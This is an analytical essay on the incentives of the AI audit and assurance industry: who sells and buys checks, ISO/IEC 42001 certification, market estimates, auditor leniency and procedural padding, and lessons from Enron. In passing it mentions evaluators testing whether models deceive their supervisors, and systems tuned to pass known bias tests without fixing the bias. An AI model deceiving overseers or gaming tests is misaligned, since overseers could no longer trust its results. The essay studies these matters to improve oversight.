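# Incentives of the AI audit and assurance industry

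## Who sells AI assurance, and who pays for it?

AI assurance is the business of checking artificial intelligence systems, or the organisations that build and use them, and reporting the result to people who did not see the check. Sellers include accountancy firms, certification bodies, software companies, law firms, consultancies and small laboratories that test AI models. Their customers range from start-ups with a single product to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The trade is young and has no standard methods. The company being examined usually chooses and pays the examiner.

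Sellers of AI assurance could earn more by making their checks longer, whether or not the extra steps lower any risk. People in the field know this danger. For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 practitioners and experts on behalf of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American one. Some of the 15 feared that weak standards would reduce assurance to symbolic compliance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite problem, that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Several of its co-authors work at organisations that test AI models, so they have an interest in more testing. But the paper also lists keeping audits from becoming a checkbox exercise among the most urgent problems.

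### The terms, and one company that buys them

Terms in AI assurance sound alike but mean different things, and an invented company, Ferrand, makes the differences easier to see. Ferrand has sixty people, and employers in Britain and New York pay to use its software, which reads job applicants' résumés and ranks them.

Ferrand first hires a compliance consultancy, which tells it which laws apply, drafts its policies and sets up a register of risks. All of this is advice to Ferrand. The consultancy doesn't state any conclusion that an outsider could rely on, and it doesn't need to run the software.

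An evaluation comes next, and it measures how the system behaves. A testing firm might run ten thousand résumés through the software in pairs that differ only in the applicant's name, and count how often the ranking changes. Ferrand's own engineers could run the same test, but a sceptical customer would trust their result less.

A third-party audit is an examination by a body independent of the company, against a law, a standard or the company's own claims. Ferrand needs one for its New York customers because the city requires bias audits of hiring software. An audit may include an evaluation, or it may consist entirely of reading documents and interviewing staff.

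Assurance, in the strict sense, is an outside party's stated conclusion, for others to rely on, about whether a claim or system meets set criteria. An employer in Manchester who has never met Ferrand's engineers can read the auditor's signed opinion and decide how much to trust it. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) uses the word more broadly in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), to cover any tool or technique for measuring and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, including work that a company does on its own products. Accountants use it more strictly. Danielle Supkis Cheek, of the accounting-software company Caseware, said in the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* that her firm prefers "evaluation report" because "assurance" is in many cases a regulated term.

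Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. Ferrand buys a certificate for how it manages AI and puts the badge on its website. Individuals can hold certificates too. BABL AI and ForHumanity, for example, certify the AI auditors they train. Accreditation is a higher body's approval of a certifier, rather than of a client like Ferrand, and it involves checking the certifier's competence and impartiality. In Britain that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), and Ferrand's customers can look for accredited certifiers in its directory.

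Ferrand now has a folder of policies, a test result, an audit report with an opinion, and a certificate. Few customers will know that only the test, and perhaps part of the audit, required anyone to run the software. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53 per cent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need a certificate before they reach the market.

"Third-party" is also ambiguous. In the usage that Groves and colleagues set out, a first party checks its own work, a second party checks under a contract with the company, and a third party has no contract with the company. Ferrand's auditor is a second party by that definition, but people commonly call it third-party or independent, and Groves and colleagues concede that the line is not clear cut in practice. "Third-party audit", as most people use it, can therefore include audits under the client-pays model, in which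 the company being audited chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so a reader of the audit report cannot tell from the label who paid.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Ferrand's certificate refers to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and reviews through which an organisation governs its AI. A certificate means that an outside body examined those arrangements, not any product, and found that they met the standard. Ferrand could hold the certificate and still sell a résumé ranker that makes poor or biased choices, because the certifier checks that Ferrand has a process for assessing such risks but does not test the rankings.

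Several people whom Groves and colleagues interviewed considered this a serious weakness. They said that many of the criteria are binary, testing whether a process exists but not how good it is. One auditor said that a company could meet certain criteria "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount". Others found the standard so vague that two firms assessing banks might interpret the same clause differently.

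These opinions come from a few people in a small sample, and an interview study cannot show whether certified companies cause less harm than uncertified ones. The same interviewees also gave reasons to want standards. With a fixed outside criterion, an auditor can show that a finding is more than personal judgement, and a client knows in advance what evidence to produce. Some regarded even an imperfect standard as progress. Still, the auditor's complaint is directly relevant to procedural growth, the increase in required documents, steps and reviews whether or not it lowers risk. If minimal and enormous efforts both comply and lead to certificates that look the same, consultants can sell the enormous effort and clients can buy the minimal one.

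Oversight of the certifiers is also recent. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), UKAS was still piloting accreditation in September 2025 for the bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS later described the work as a continuing global project.

### The sellers

The types of seller differ in what they examine and how they earn fees, although many firms fall into more than one row.

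| Seller | What it mainly checks | Usual way of charging |
|---|---|---|
| Large accountancy firms | Management processes and controls, sometimes system behaviour | A fee for each engagement |
| Certification and testing bodies | Management processes, or a system's algorithms and data | A fee for each audit, with repeat visits |
| Specialist AI evaluators | Behaviour of models, and increasingly a developer's internal safeguards | Contract fees, or grants instead of fees |
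| Compliance software firms | Documents, records and automatically collected metrics | Subscription |
| Law and consulting firms | Documents and legal duties | Time, or a fixed price for a project |

The big accountancy firms moved into AI assurance for the revenue and were open about it. In *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*, Kissin (2025) reported for the Financial Times that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing AI assurance services, and compared the opportunity to the money auditors had made from checking companies' environmental, social and governance figures. KPMG, the other Big Four firm, announced its own services that September, according to Bramwell (2025) in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*.

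Accountants have a model for this work in the System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. In a SOC 2 engagement, an accountant examines the controls a service company uses to keep its customers' data secure, available and private. People in the profession expect AI reports to look similar. PwC already goes further for some clients, checking whether their chatbots answer questions accurately. What the accountant examines depends partly on the client. Supkis Cheek told the Journal of Accountancy that in "scope negotiation" the vendor considers which risks it wants to guard against, and the answer helps to determine the criteria. This admission is more useful because the article makes the case for hiring accountants and its author works for the American accountants' professional body.

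Fear of being sued gives audit firms a reason to hold back. Pragasen Morgan of EY told Kissin that neither EY nor its rivals were ready to give complete assurance over an AI model, because models change over time and do not always react in the same way. He also pointed to the large liabilities a firm could face if a product it had assured failed. By August 2026 the firms had become bolder in their marketing. Deloitte (2026) announced services "combining advisory and assurance", from designing governance frameworks to reports by outside auditors, and Deloitte's *Specialized Assurance* page advertises both "readiness services" and "independent attestation". Accountants' independence rules limit what a firm may do for any one client, so advertising both services does not mean selling both to the same client. But a firm that earns fees from preparing companies for examination still has an interest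 in companies being examined.

Certification bodies can examine either paperwork or systems, depending on what the client orders. The British Standards Institution (BSI), for example, offers to test a customer's algorithms, models and datasets to see whether the AI performs as intended. Clients buy this kind of testing separately from a management-system certificate, which normally runs for three years with a visit each year and so gives the certification body recurring income.

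Specialist evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce concentrate on what models do. They might test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, or whether it deceives the people supervising it. Their work has lately moved closer to auditing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model, shortly before release, miss dangers that arise while the developer is still using the model internally, and that many risks depend on a developer's procedures and controls as much as on the model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Its technical argument is good, but it also has a commercial interest, since embedded work is a larger job than a test before release and Apollo promotes its own product, Watcher, on the same website. *OpenAI holt vier unabhängige Prüfer ins eigene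 Haus* (Dobler, 2026) reported that OpenAI engaged Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under a White House accord, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Compliance software firms sell dashboards that collect data from a company's systems and automatically report on its compliance with, for example, the EU AI Act. The quality of governance tools in general is uncertain. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum review that found more than 38 per cent of the tools it examined mentioned, recommended or incorporated metrics that could result in harm. Mentioning such a metric is less serious than using one, so the figure is probably an upper limit.

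Law firms and consultancies interpret the rules for clients. They often advertise by publishing free notes on new policy, such as *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance*, the lawyer Whittaker's summary of the British roadmap. The related market for data assurance suggests how common consulting may be in AI assurance. The Open Data Institute's *Data assurance market* counted 669 British data-assurance firms with a consulting business model, against 73 that sold subscriptions and 37 that sold licences. Consultants who charge for their time earn more when the work takes longer. Software sellers don't benefit directly from longer work, but their product is easier to sell when the law imposes more duties.

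### Where the money comes from

Clients pay for most commercial assurance. Brundage and colleagues found that frontier developers grant access through individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and that these developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

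Philanthropy matters mainly to the specialist evaluators. In a blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that many of the twelve research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charitable giving to where it does most good and has taken a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. The evidence is largely that evaluators, funders and AI developers share board members and that people move between them, which shows close ties but not that a funder ever changed a finding. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reported doubts about the evaluators' independence. Relying on grants gives an evaluator less need to please the company it examines, but more reason to share its donors' view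 of which risks matter.

Governments pay as well. The UK has set aside £11 million for an AI Assurance Innovation Fund to develop new methods, after an earlier competition gave just over £500,000 to four teams working on bias audits. It also runs and funds the AI Security Institute, which studies the security risks of advanced AI. Kissin noted that some insurers had begun to cover losses from malfunctioning AI tools. Because these insurers must pay when a tool such as a chatbot fails, they have reason to want checks that find faults, whoever pays for the checks.

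### How large the industry is

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, working with the consultancy Frontier Economics, estimated that the British AI assurance market in 2024 had 524 firms, 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus the cost of what they buy in. It judged the market larger, relative to the economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France.

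Of the 524 firms, 225 are AI developers, 182 are diversified firms that sell assurance among other things, 84 specialise in AI assurance and 33 are companies that adopted AI and assure it in-house. Nearly half therefore either build AI themselves or check their own use of it. DSIT left out charities, universities and research organisations because they do not sell commercially, so some of the best-known evaluators may not appear. If assurance must come from an outside party, the industry is much smaller than £1 billion. The specialised firms account for about £360 million. Their number has grown quickly, from 17 in a 2023 government study to 84, although that study covered the whole AI sector and its search for them may have been less thorough.

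The UK government repeats the count of 524 in the foreword to its roadmap, then a few paragraphs later refers to 161 "UK-based assurance firms" without explaining the difference.

Forecasts vary even more. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* forecasts £6.53 billion by 2035, assuming that the market keeps growing at about the pace of the previous five years, which works out at 18 or 19 per cent a year. The roadmap, published ten months later, gives £18.8 billion by the same date "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". That would require growth of about 30 per cent a year, and the roadmap does not explain how the figure was calculated. Both figures are still in use. *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, a June 2026 announcement from BCS, the chartered institute for IT, opens with the £18.8 billion but later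 quotes Sue Daley of the trade body techUK referring to sixfold growth, which matches the lower forecast.

All of these parties want the market to grow. DSIT has made its growth a policy aim, and Frontier Economics based its conclusion that demand was below its potential partly on interviews with stakeholders. The count of firms may still be right, but the forecasts deserve little weight. Growth is easier to observe in the neighbouring field of AI security services, where the UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* records a rise from 66 providers in one study to 111 in the next, a year later. Growth may also be uneven. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found that a range of factors still limited both supply and demand.

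### The British plan for the industry

These figures don't measure whether the checks work. The UK government's roadmap describes the quality of the goods and services on sale as "currently unclear". It also reports that assurance firms struggle to find people with the right skills and to get the information they need from the companies they examine.

Ministers considered three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual practitioners, as other professions do; certifying the processes that assurance firms use, such as a bias audit; and accrediting the firms. They chose to begin with practitioners because they thought the market was too immature for the other two. Certifying processes, in particular, might suggest a consensus on good practice that does not exist and might lock in methods that ought to change. This reasoning is sensible, but all three options check the seller's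 credentials or methods, and none involves repeating an audit to see whether its finding was right.

A consortium led by BCS began work in June 2026, for an initial year, on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that auditors need from clients. Its founding members include BSI, UKAS and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Ada Lovelace Institute had reason to expect slow progress, because Groves and colleagues had found that their interviewees broadly agreed on the purpose of AI assurance and the expertise it takes (technical, legal and in risk management), but described no coherent set of activities.

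### Why companies buy

Some of the demand for AI assurance comes from law. New York City requires bias audits, Illinois has an audit law for frontier developers, and the EU requires audits of large online platforms under its Digital Services Act and conformity assessment of high-risk systems under its AI Act. Procurement creates more demand, and DSIT planned to include a free self-assessment tool, AI Management Essentials, in the rules for government purchasing. Customers also want reassurance, and members of the public in DSIT's focus groups looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a certification mark. Insurers consider assurance when deciding what to cover, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, though techUK represents an industry that would benefit if they did.

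DSIT's economic analysis found that most buyers currently seek assurance to protect their reputation and may not appreciate its other benefits. They also know some checks far better than others. In DSIT's survey of business leaders, 98 per cent were familiar with risk assessments, 94 per cent with compliance audits, and 94 per cent with performance testing, which involves running the system. Only 35 per cent had heard of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to make it fail.

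## Why could selling assurance reward more procedure instead of less risk?

A company that buys assurance to protect its reputation, and whose managers have never heard of red teaming, cannot easily judge how much checking it needs, so it relies on a seller who can. The seller may then add procedures to earn more fees, or report more favourably than the evidence warrants because a bad report could lose the client.

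Auditors who add procedures to earn higher fees waste the client's money, whereas leniency harms the people who rely on the report and may please the client. Because the two problems have different causes, fixing one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

### What the buyer cannot judge

Economists call a service a credence good if its buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, how much of it they needed. Car repair is the usual example. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe three ways a mechanic can fail a customer. The mechanic can do too little (undertreatment), replace an engine that only needed adjusting (overtreatment), or adjust the engine and bill for a new one (overcharging). If the car runs again, the customer cannot tell whether the repair was excessive.

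How a mechanic is tempted to cheat depends on what the customer can check. If the customer can't see the work and pays only for a running car, the mechanic is tempted to do a small repair and bill for a large one, since doing the large one would only raise his costs. If the customer asks to see the old parts, the mechanic can't bill for imaginary work, so he is tempted to replace parts that were fine. AI assurance mostly resembles the second case. Ferrand, the invented maker of résumé-ranking software, can count the policies and risk assessments its consultancy delivers but can't tell how many of them it needed.

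In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, markets can keep experts honest if customers are alike, if taking a diagnosis to a different expert for treatment is costly, and if customers can either verify the work or have a legal remedy when the expert does too little. Experts then post prices that earn them the same profit whichever treatment they recommend, so they have no reason to lie. Billing by time removes this balance because longer jobs earn more. Taxi fares have a similar problem, but the fixed part of the fare reduces it by giving drivers a reason to finish one trip and start another.

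The quality of assurance is harder to judge than that of car repair, because the owner of a badly repaired car finds out when it breaks down again. Ferrand's software ran before the audit and will keep running after it, so no breakdown would reveal a bad audit. If the software ranks women below equally good men, rejected applicants bear the harm, and they and Ferrand may never notice. So under the theory, auditors could as easily check too little as too much.

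In other trades, some experts do give in to the temptation to sell customers more than they need. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes an experiment in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. In Athens, taxi drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the city on detours about twice as long as those they took with locals. American doctors who bought their own MRI scanners, and could bill for the scans, ordered many more of them. These doctors are the closest parallel to AI assurance, because they decided what the patient needed and also sold it. None of this evidence concerns auditors, though, and most of the dentists recommended no treatment.

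### Other rewards for a longer procedure

Sellers of assurance have reasons to add procedure even when they don't charge by the hour. One reason is to protect themselves from blame. After a failure, a court or a journalist will ask what the auditor did, and a firm with a thick file can show that it took care, even if nothing in the file relates to the fault. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) repeats a warning from older legal scholarship that auditors who fear liability may propose wasteful amounts of compliance work. The client's compliance manager may not object, because the company pays for the extra documents and the manager takes the blame if one is missing. Buyer and seller then agree on the excess, unlike in the standard example of a mechanic who sells a car owner unnecessary repairs.

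Complexity can also keep out competitors. Suppose, to use invented figures, a firm must spend £500,000 on training and templates before it can audit against a complicated standard. A firm with 500 clients can recover that by charging each £1,000, while a newcomer with ten clients must charge each £50,000. The large firm loses little when the standard becomes more complicated, and gains some protection from competition. But complexity can also help newcomers, since some of the small firms Langenbucher describes entered the market by specialising in a single law or technical question.

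A firm that sells advice on a requirement and also checks compliance with it earns twice from every new requirement. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacists partly for this reason. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, separation works well where diagnosis and treatment share little work, as with prescribing and selling drugs, but badly where they share a lot, as in surgery or car repair. Assurance is probably closer to car repair, because a consultancy that has traced how data moves through Ferrand's software has already done some of the auditor's work, and a separate auditor must charge Ferrand for doing it again.

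Vague requirements make it easier to sell more procedure without reducing risk. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes and found that nearly all had specific rules limiting what an audit covered. They warned that audits of algorithms, which often lack such rules, could become unfocused and expensive. If no one has defined when an audit is complete, the seller has a large say in when it ends.

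### Why auditors go easy on clients

Auditors may be lenient because their clients pay them. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, point out that the managers who choose the auditor can also dismiss it, and that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Some auditors also quote a low price for the first audit in the hope of raising it later or selling the client other services. By 1999, the major accountancy firms earned 66 per cent of their revenue and 70 per cent of their profit from work other than auditing. Moore and colleagues cite studies both for and against the claim that consulting fees biased the audits.

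A large firm can absorb the loss of one client, but the loss would often seriously harm the partner in charge of that client, because partners build careers on particular accounts.

Opinion shopping can produce lenient audits even if every auditor is honest. If ten auditors sincerely differ in how strictly they read a standard, and clients prefer the five more lenient ones, those five will grow and the stricter five will shrink.

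Auditors may also change their judgements without noticing. Moore and colleagues call this moral seduction and describe how it could develop over several years. In the first year, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was doubtful. By the fourth, the auditor and client are hiding the problem together. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* reports that the American accountants' professional body has long taken the opposite view, that auditors can be independent enough for others to rely on their work.

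Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested part of this idea on 139 auditors at one of the Big Four firms. Each auditor read five difficult accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29 per cent of the time, and the second group 21 per cent. The difference between the groups' own valuations, a second measure, fell just short of statistical significance. The gap in approvals was modest, but no real client, fee or career was at stake. The auditors also had reason to be careful, since they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen.

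A second experiment in the same paper had members of the public act as agents for the buyer or seller of an invented company. Each agent valued the company privately and earned a bonus for coming close to independent experts' valuation of $14 million. The sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Whether agents received a fixed fee, a share of the gain or the hope of future work made no significant difference to these valuations. With only 56 agents in six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. But if the result is right, changing how the client pays will not remove much of the bias while the auditor still works for the client. A more thorough reform would take the choice of auditor away from the client, as an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat did.

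### What 100 hours of work earn the auditor

An example with invented numbers shows how the two distortions combine. Ferrand's auditor can spend 100 hours either reading policies and records or doing adversarial testing (red teaming), in which it feeds the résumé ranker misleading and unusual applications. Either kind of work costs the auditor £120 an hour, and the auditor charges Ferrand either £200 an hour or a fixed £20,000. Its profit is £8,000 for either kind of work under either fee, before considering the effect of what it finds.

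Now suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the ranker has a serious fault. Testing would always find the fault, while document review would find it one time in eight, so the overall chance that document review finds a fault is 5 per cent. Half of all clients leave after a serious finding, and losing Ferrand would cost the auditor £30,000 in future profit. The expected cost of lost business is therefore £6,000 for testing (0.40 × 0.5 × £30,000) and £750 for document review (0.05 × 0.5 × £30,000). The table shows the auditor's expected profit from each, and from a longer and a shorter document review, assuming that length does not change what the review finds.

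| Work done | Profit at £200 an hour | Profit at a fixed £20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours of adversarial testing | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| 100 hours of document review | £7,250 | £7,250 |
| 150 hours of document review | £11,250 | £1,250 |
| 40 hours of document review | £2,450 | £14,450 |

The auditor earns the most by reading for 150 hours under the hourly fee and for 40 hours under the fixed fee. A fixed fee therefore removes the reward for padding but rewards haste. Under either fee, the auditor earns £5,250 less by testing than by reading for the same number of hours, because testing finds more.

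An auditor who tests and finds the fault can keep the client and avoid the £6,000 loss by being lenient and calling the fault minor. But the auditor can also avoid most of the loss without misreporting anything, by choosing work that seldom reveals a fault.

Ferrand may be content with this. Fifty more hours of document review cost it £10,000, while a report of a serious fault might cost it £150,000 in repairs and lost customers. Ferrand will therefore accept more paperwork much more readily than an adverse finding. A long report with a mild conclusion will probably also impress its customers more than a short one, so the audit can end up both too long and too lenient.

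The table leaves out the harm to job applicants. Suppose an undiscovered fault does £500,000 of damage to them. Testing then prevents £200,000 of expected harm, and document review prevents £25,000. If the damage were £5 million instead, every figure in the table would stay the same, because the auditor's profit depends on fees, costs and future business, not on how much the audit reduces the risk.

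The result depends heavily on the assumption that clients leave after bad findings. A client that wanted to find its faults before its customers did would value testing and might drop an auditor who missed something. If most clients behaved like that, testing could be the more profitable work.

### Ritual and symbol

Sociologists have explained the growth of procedure without assuming that anyone is greedy. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) argues that the demands people place on audits fit badly with what auditors can do, and that audits often harm the organisations they examine by imposing their own values. At Ferrand, engineers might spend their time on things an auditor can easily check, such as a signed risk register, and neglect things that are hard to record, such as a suspicion that the software undervalues people who took time off to raise children.

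More than two decades later, Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, traced the expansion to the audit trail, the chain of records that lets an outsider reconstruct what an organisation did. On this account, keeping such a trail tends to create the conditions for more of it. With AI, for example, an auditor who finds no record of who approved a model might recommend an approval form, which the next auditor would then check. Power still argues in the same paper that accounting and auditing can add value, and later published a self-critical essay, *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (2022), on how the original thesis came about.

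American civil rights law banned discrimination at work in general terms and left open what an employer had to do. According to *Working Law*, by the sociologist Lauren Edelman (2016), employers responded by adopting policies and grievance procedures, their lawyers presented these in court as a defence, and judges gradually came to treat such procedures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination. Edelman uses the term "symbolic compliance" for procedures that signal obedience to the law but change little in practice.

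*Let's Talk* (2019), a review essay that applies Edelman's book to financial regulation, picks out three of the causes of symbolic compliance that Edelman identified: ambiguous law, a lack of clear measures of outcome, and professionals who interpret the law for companies. AI assurance has all three. Auditors have complained that ISO/IEC 42001 tests whether a process exists, not how good it is. Symbolic compliance can satisfy such a standard. Companies can also use a real test symbolically. Raji and colleagues mention the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which advertised that a civil liberties group's test method had shown it to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups". That figure did not address the lawsuits over how Clearview had obtained its photographs of faces.

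If Edelman is right, changing auditors' fees will not be enough, because courts and customers would still accept the symbol, so companies would still buy it. Measuring outcomes would help more, for example by counting how often Ferrand's software ranks equally qualified people differently. Edelman's work also leaves open when symbolic procedures start to have real effects. For example, an employee may win a complaint through an office that the employer set up for show.

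### A model of careful and idle inspectors

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a market in which governments set safety targets and AI companies must hire private regulators to show that they meet the targets. These regulators resemble auditors but can slow down a company they catch behaving unsafely.

Each private regulator first chooses high or low quality. High quality costs one unit and gives a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe company, while low quality costs nothing and catches no unsafe companies. The companies see this choice and then decide whether to be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when they face a high-quality regulator. Unsafe companies develop AI faster and are more likely to win the market, but they risk a disaster.

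The government can pay the regulators in two ways. Under a bounty, it pays a regulator 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company. Under what Bova and colleagues call vigilant incentives, it pays every regulator 1.2 units and takes the money back from any that let an unsafe company through. The table shows what a regulator earns with these values, which most of the paper's simulations use.

| How companies behave | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
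|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under high quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail when companies adapt, as the bottom row shows. A high-quality regulator deters companies from behaving unsafely, so it catches nobody and earns nothing to cover its costs. A larger bounty would not help, because there would still be nobody to catch. With vigilant incentives, a high-quality regulator in the same row earns 0.2 after costs, while a low-quality one earns 0. In general, the payment must be larger than the extra cost of high quality divided by 1 − *p*², where *p* is a low-quality regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. Here *p* is zero and the extra cost is 1, so a payment of 1.2 is enough.

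The other two rows show when even vigilant incentives fail. If companies are safe anyway, a regulator earns more by doing nothing. If companies are unsafe regardless, a good regulator misses too many of them to keep its payment. In the simulations, where regulators and companies gradually copied their more successful peers, many regulators chose high quality, but some always remained idle. Raising the payment produced more good regulators but also slowed companies down when the risk was too small to justify it.

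In the model, regulators can't earn more by lengthening their procedures or pleasing companies, although Bova and colleagues say in their discussion that companies would probably pay more to regulators they expected to be favourable. Even without these distortions, careful checking doesn't pay for itself. The government has to reward regulators for deterring unsafe behaviour, and it must be able to find out for itself what they missed, which a real government would find difficult.

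### What holds auditors in check

Gatekeeper theory gives the main reason to expect honest audits. A gatekeeper is a private party who can hinder a client's misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as an auditor does by refusing to sign the accounts. An auditor with a hundred clients has a reputation worth far more than any one client's fee, so risking it for a single dishonest client would be foolish.

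Langenbucher collects several weaknesses that critics have found in this argument. Outsiders often cannot see that a gatekeeper has failed. A single client's fees may be worth more to a gatekeeper than its reputation, especially if the client also buys consulting. Some firms may even profit from being known as accommodating. Langenbucher adds that the specialist newcomers in AI assurance have not yet built the reputation that established auditors have.

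We can estimate from Ferrand's numbers how strong the threat to reputation would need to be. Document review misses a serious fault in 35 per cent of cases and earns the auditor £5,250 more than testing. To cancel that advantage, each missed fault must cost the auditor £15,000 on average. If only one missed fault in twenty is discovered and traced to the auditor, the loss in that one case must reach £300,000, fifteen times the fee. A Big Four firm could lose more than that, but a start-up with six clients might have far less to lose.

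Legal liability would add to the auditor's loss. It already worries large firms, as EY's caution about assuring AI models shows. But Moore and colleagues doubted in 2006 that a distant, uncertain penalty could outweigh the immediate reward of keeping a client happy. Their later experiments suggest another problem, because an auditor who sincerely believes a biased judgement sees no reason to correct it. Liability also gives auditors a reason to produce paperwork that protects them.

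The best objection to the theory of procedural growth is that clients dislike high fees. Auditors who quote low prices to win clients don't seem able to lengthen the work as they please. When the client decides what the audit covers, the audit will more often be too thin than too long. Padding survives only if something stops the client from refusing it, such as a law, a large customer that insists on a certificate, or a manager's fear of blame. The same company may therefore buy too much documentation where a rule requires it and no adversarial testing where no rule does. That would fit complaints about both excessive paperwork and too little scrutiny of AI systems.

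Records are also valuable, which the example of Ferrand understated by treating reading and testing as alternatives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares what auditors can learn from different kinds of access. An auditor who can only question a system and read its answers has to guess which questions matter. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the bias.

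Documentation of the training data, the methods and the developer's own tests helps an auditor design better tests and trace faults to their causes. Ferrand's records might show that the ranker learned from one bank's past hiring decisions. An auditor would then know to look for that bank's habits, which a test that only swaps applicants' names could miss. Twenty hours of reading followed by 80 of testing may well find more faults than 100 hours of testing alone. Several of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from wider access, but the technical argument doesn't depend on who makes it. How much the records help depends on their quality. Casper and colleagues note that a short summary of a model is much less informative than full documentation of how the developer trained and tested it.

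### How to tell waste from useful procedure

An audit can be long without being wasteful, and careful companies ought to pass, so a high pass rate doesn't prove that auditors are lenient. The number of faults auditors report is not a much better measure of their work. In the model by Bova and colleagues, a regulator that finds nothing may be a good one, because companies behave well when it is watching, or it may not be looking.

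A researcher could separate these cases by planting known faults in copies of a system like Ferrand's and giving them to auditors who follow either a long procedure or a short one. If both groups find 12 of 40 faults, the extra steps add nothing to detection, but if the auditors using the long procedure find 25, the steps are worth paying for. Bova and colleagues treat the detection rate as a crucial measure of the health of a regulatory market. Assurance firms could measure it now, at least for the kinds of fault that a researcher can think of planting.

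Some procedures may be useful even if they don't find faults. A record of who approved a model can help investigators after an accident, and having to write a justification may make an engineer reconsider. These benefits should leave evidence, such as a record that someone consulted after an incident, a release delayed by a review, or a change to the software. If a company has required a document for three years and cannot name one decision it changed, the document is probably waste. It may still be worth keeping if it guards against a rare disaster, but its defenders should be able to name that disaster.

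Another way to look for unnecessary work is to compare what well-informed buyers and other buyers purchase. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family, which suggests that some of the operations were unnecessary. By the same logic, if much of the document review in audits is unnecessary, companies that employ former auditors should buy fewer hours of it than similar companies that don't. This difference would be evidence of unnecessary review only if the companies with former auditors had systems that were no more faulty and weren't doing the same work themselves.

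Changes in how auditors charge would help show why audits take as many hours as they do. If a firm switches from hourly to fixed fees and its audits become much shorter, a backcheck (a second, independent measurement of what the auditor reported) can show whether accuracy also fell. If it did, at least some of the extra hours had made the audits more accurate.

Backchecks are also the best way to detect leniency, because lenient auditors make most of their mistakes in the client's favour, while honest auditors err in both directions and sometimes report a problem that is not there. The theory also predicts that errors will be more one-sided when the client chose the auditor, and that auditors who report serious faults will lose more clients than those who don't. If backchecks found errors in both directions equally often, and clients stayed with their strictest auditors, the case that AI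 auditors are lenient would be weak.

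## What did financial auditing show after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accountancy firms, audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether Enron's accounting made it too risky to keep as a client. They noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. By the end of 2001 Enron had restated several years of profits and filed for bankruptcy.

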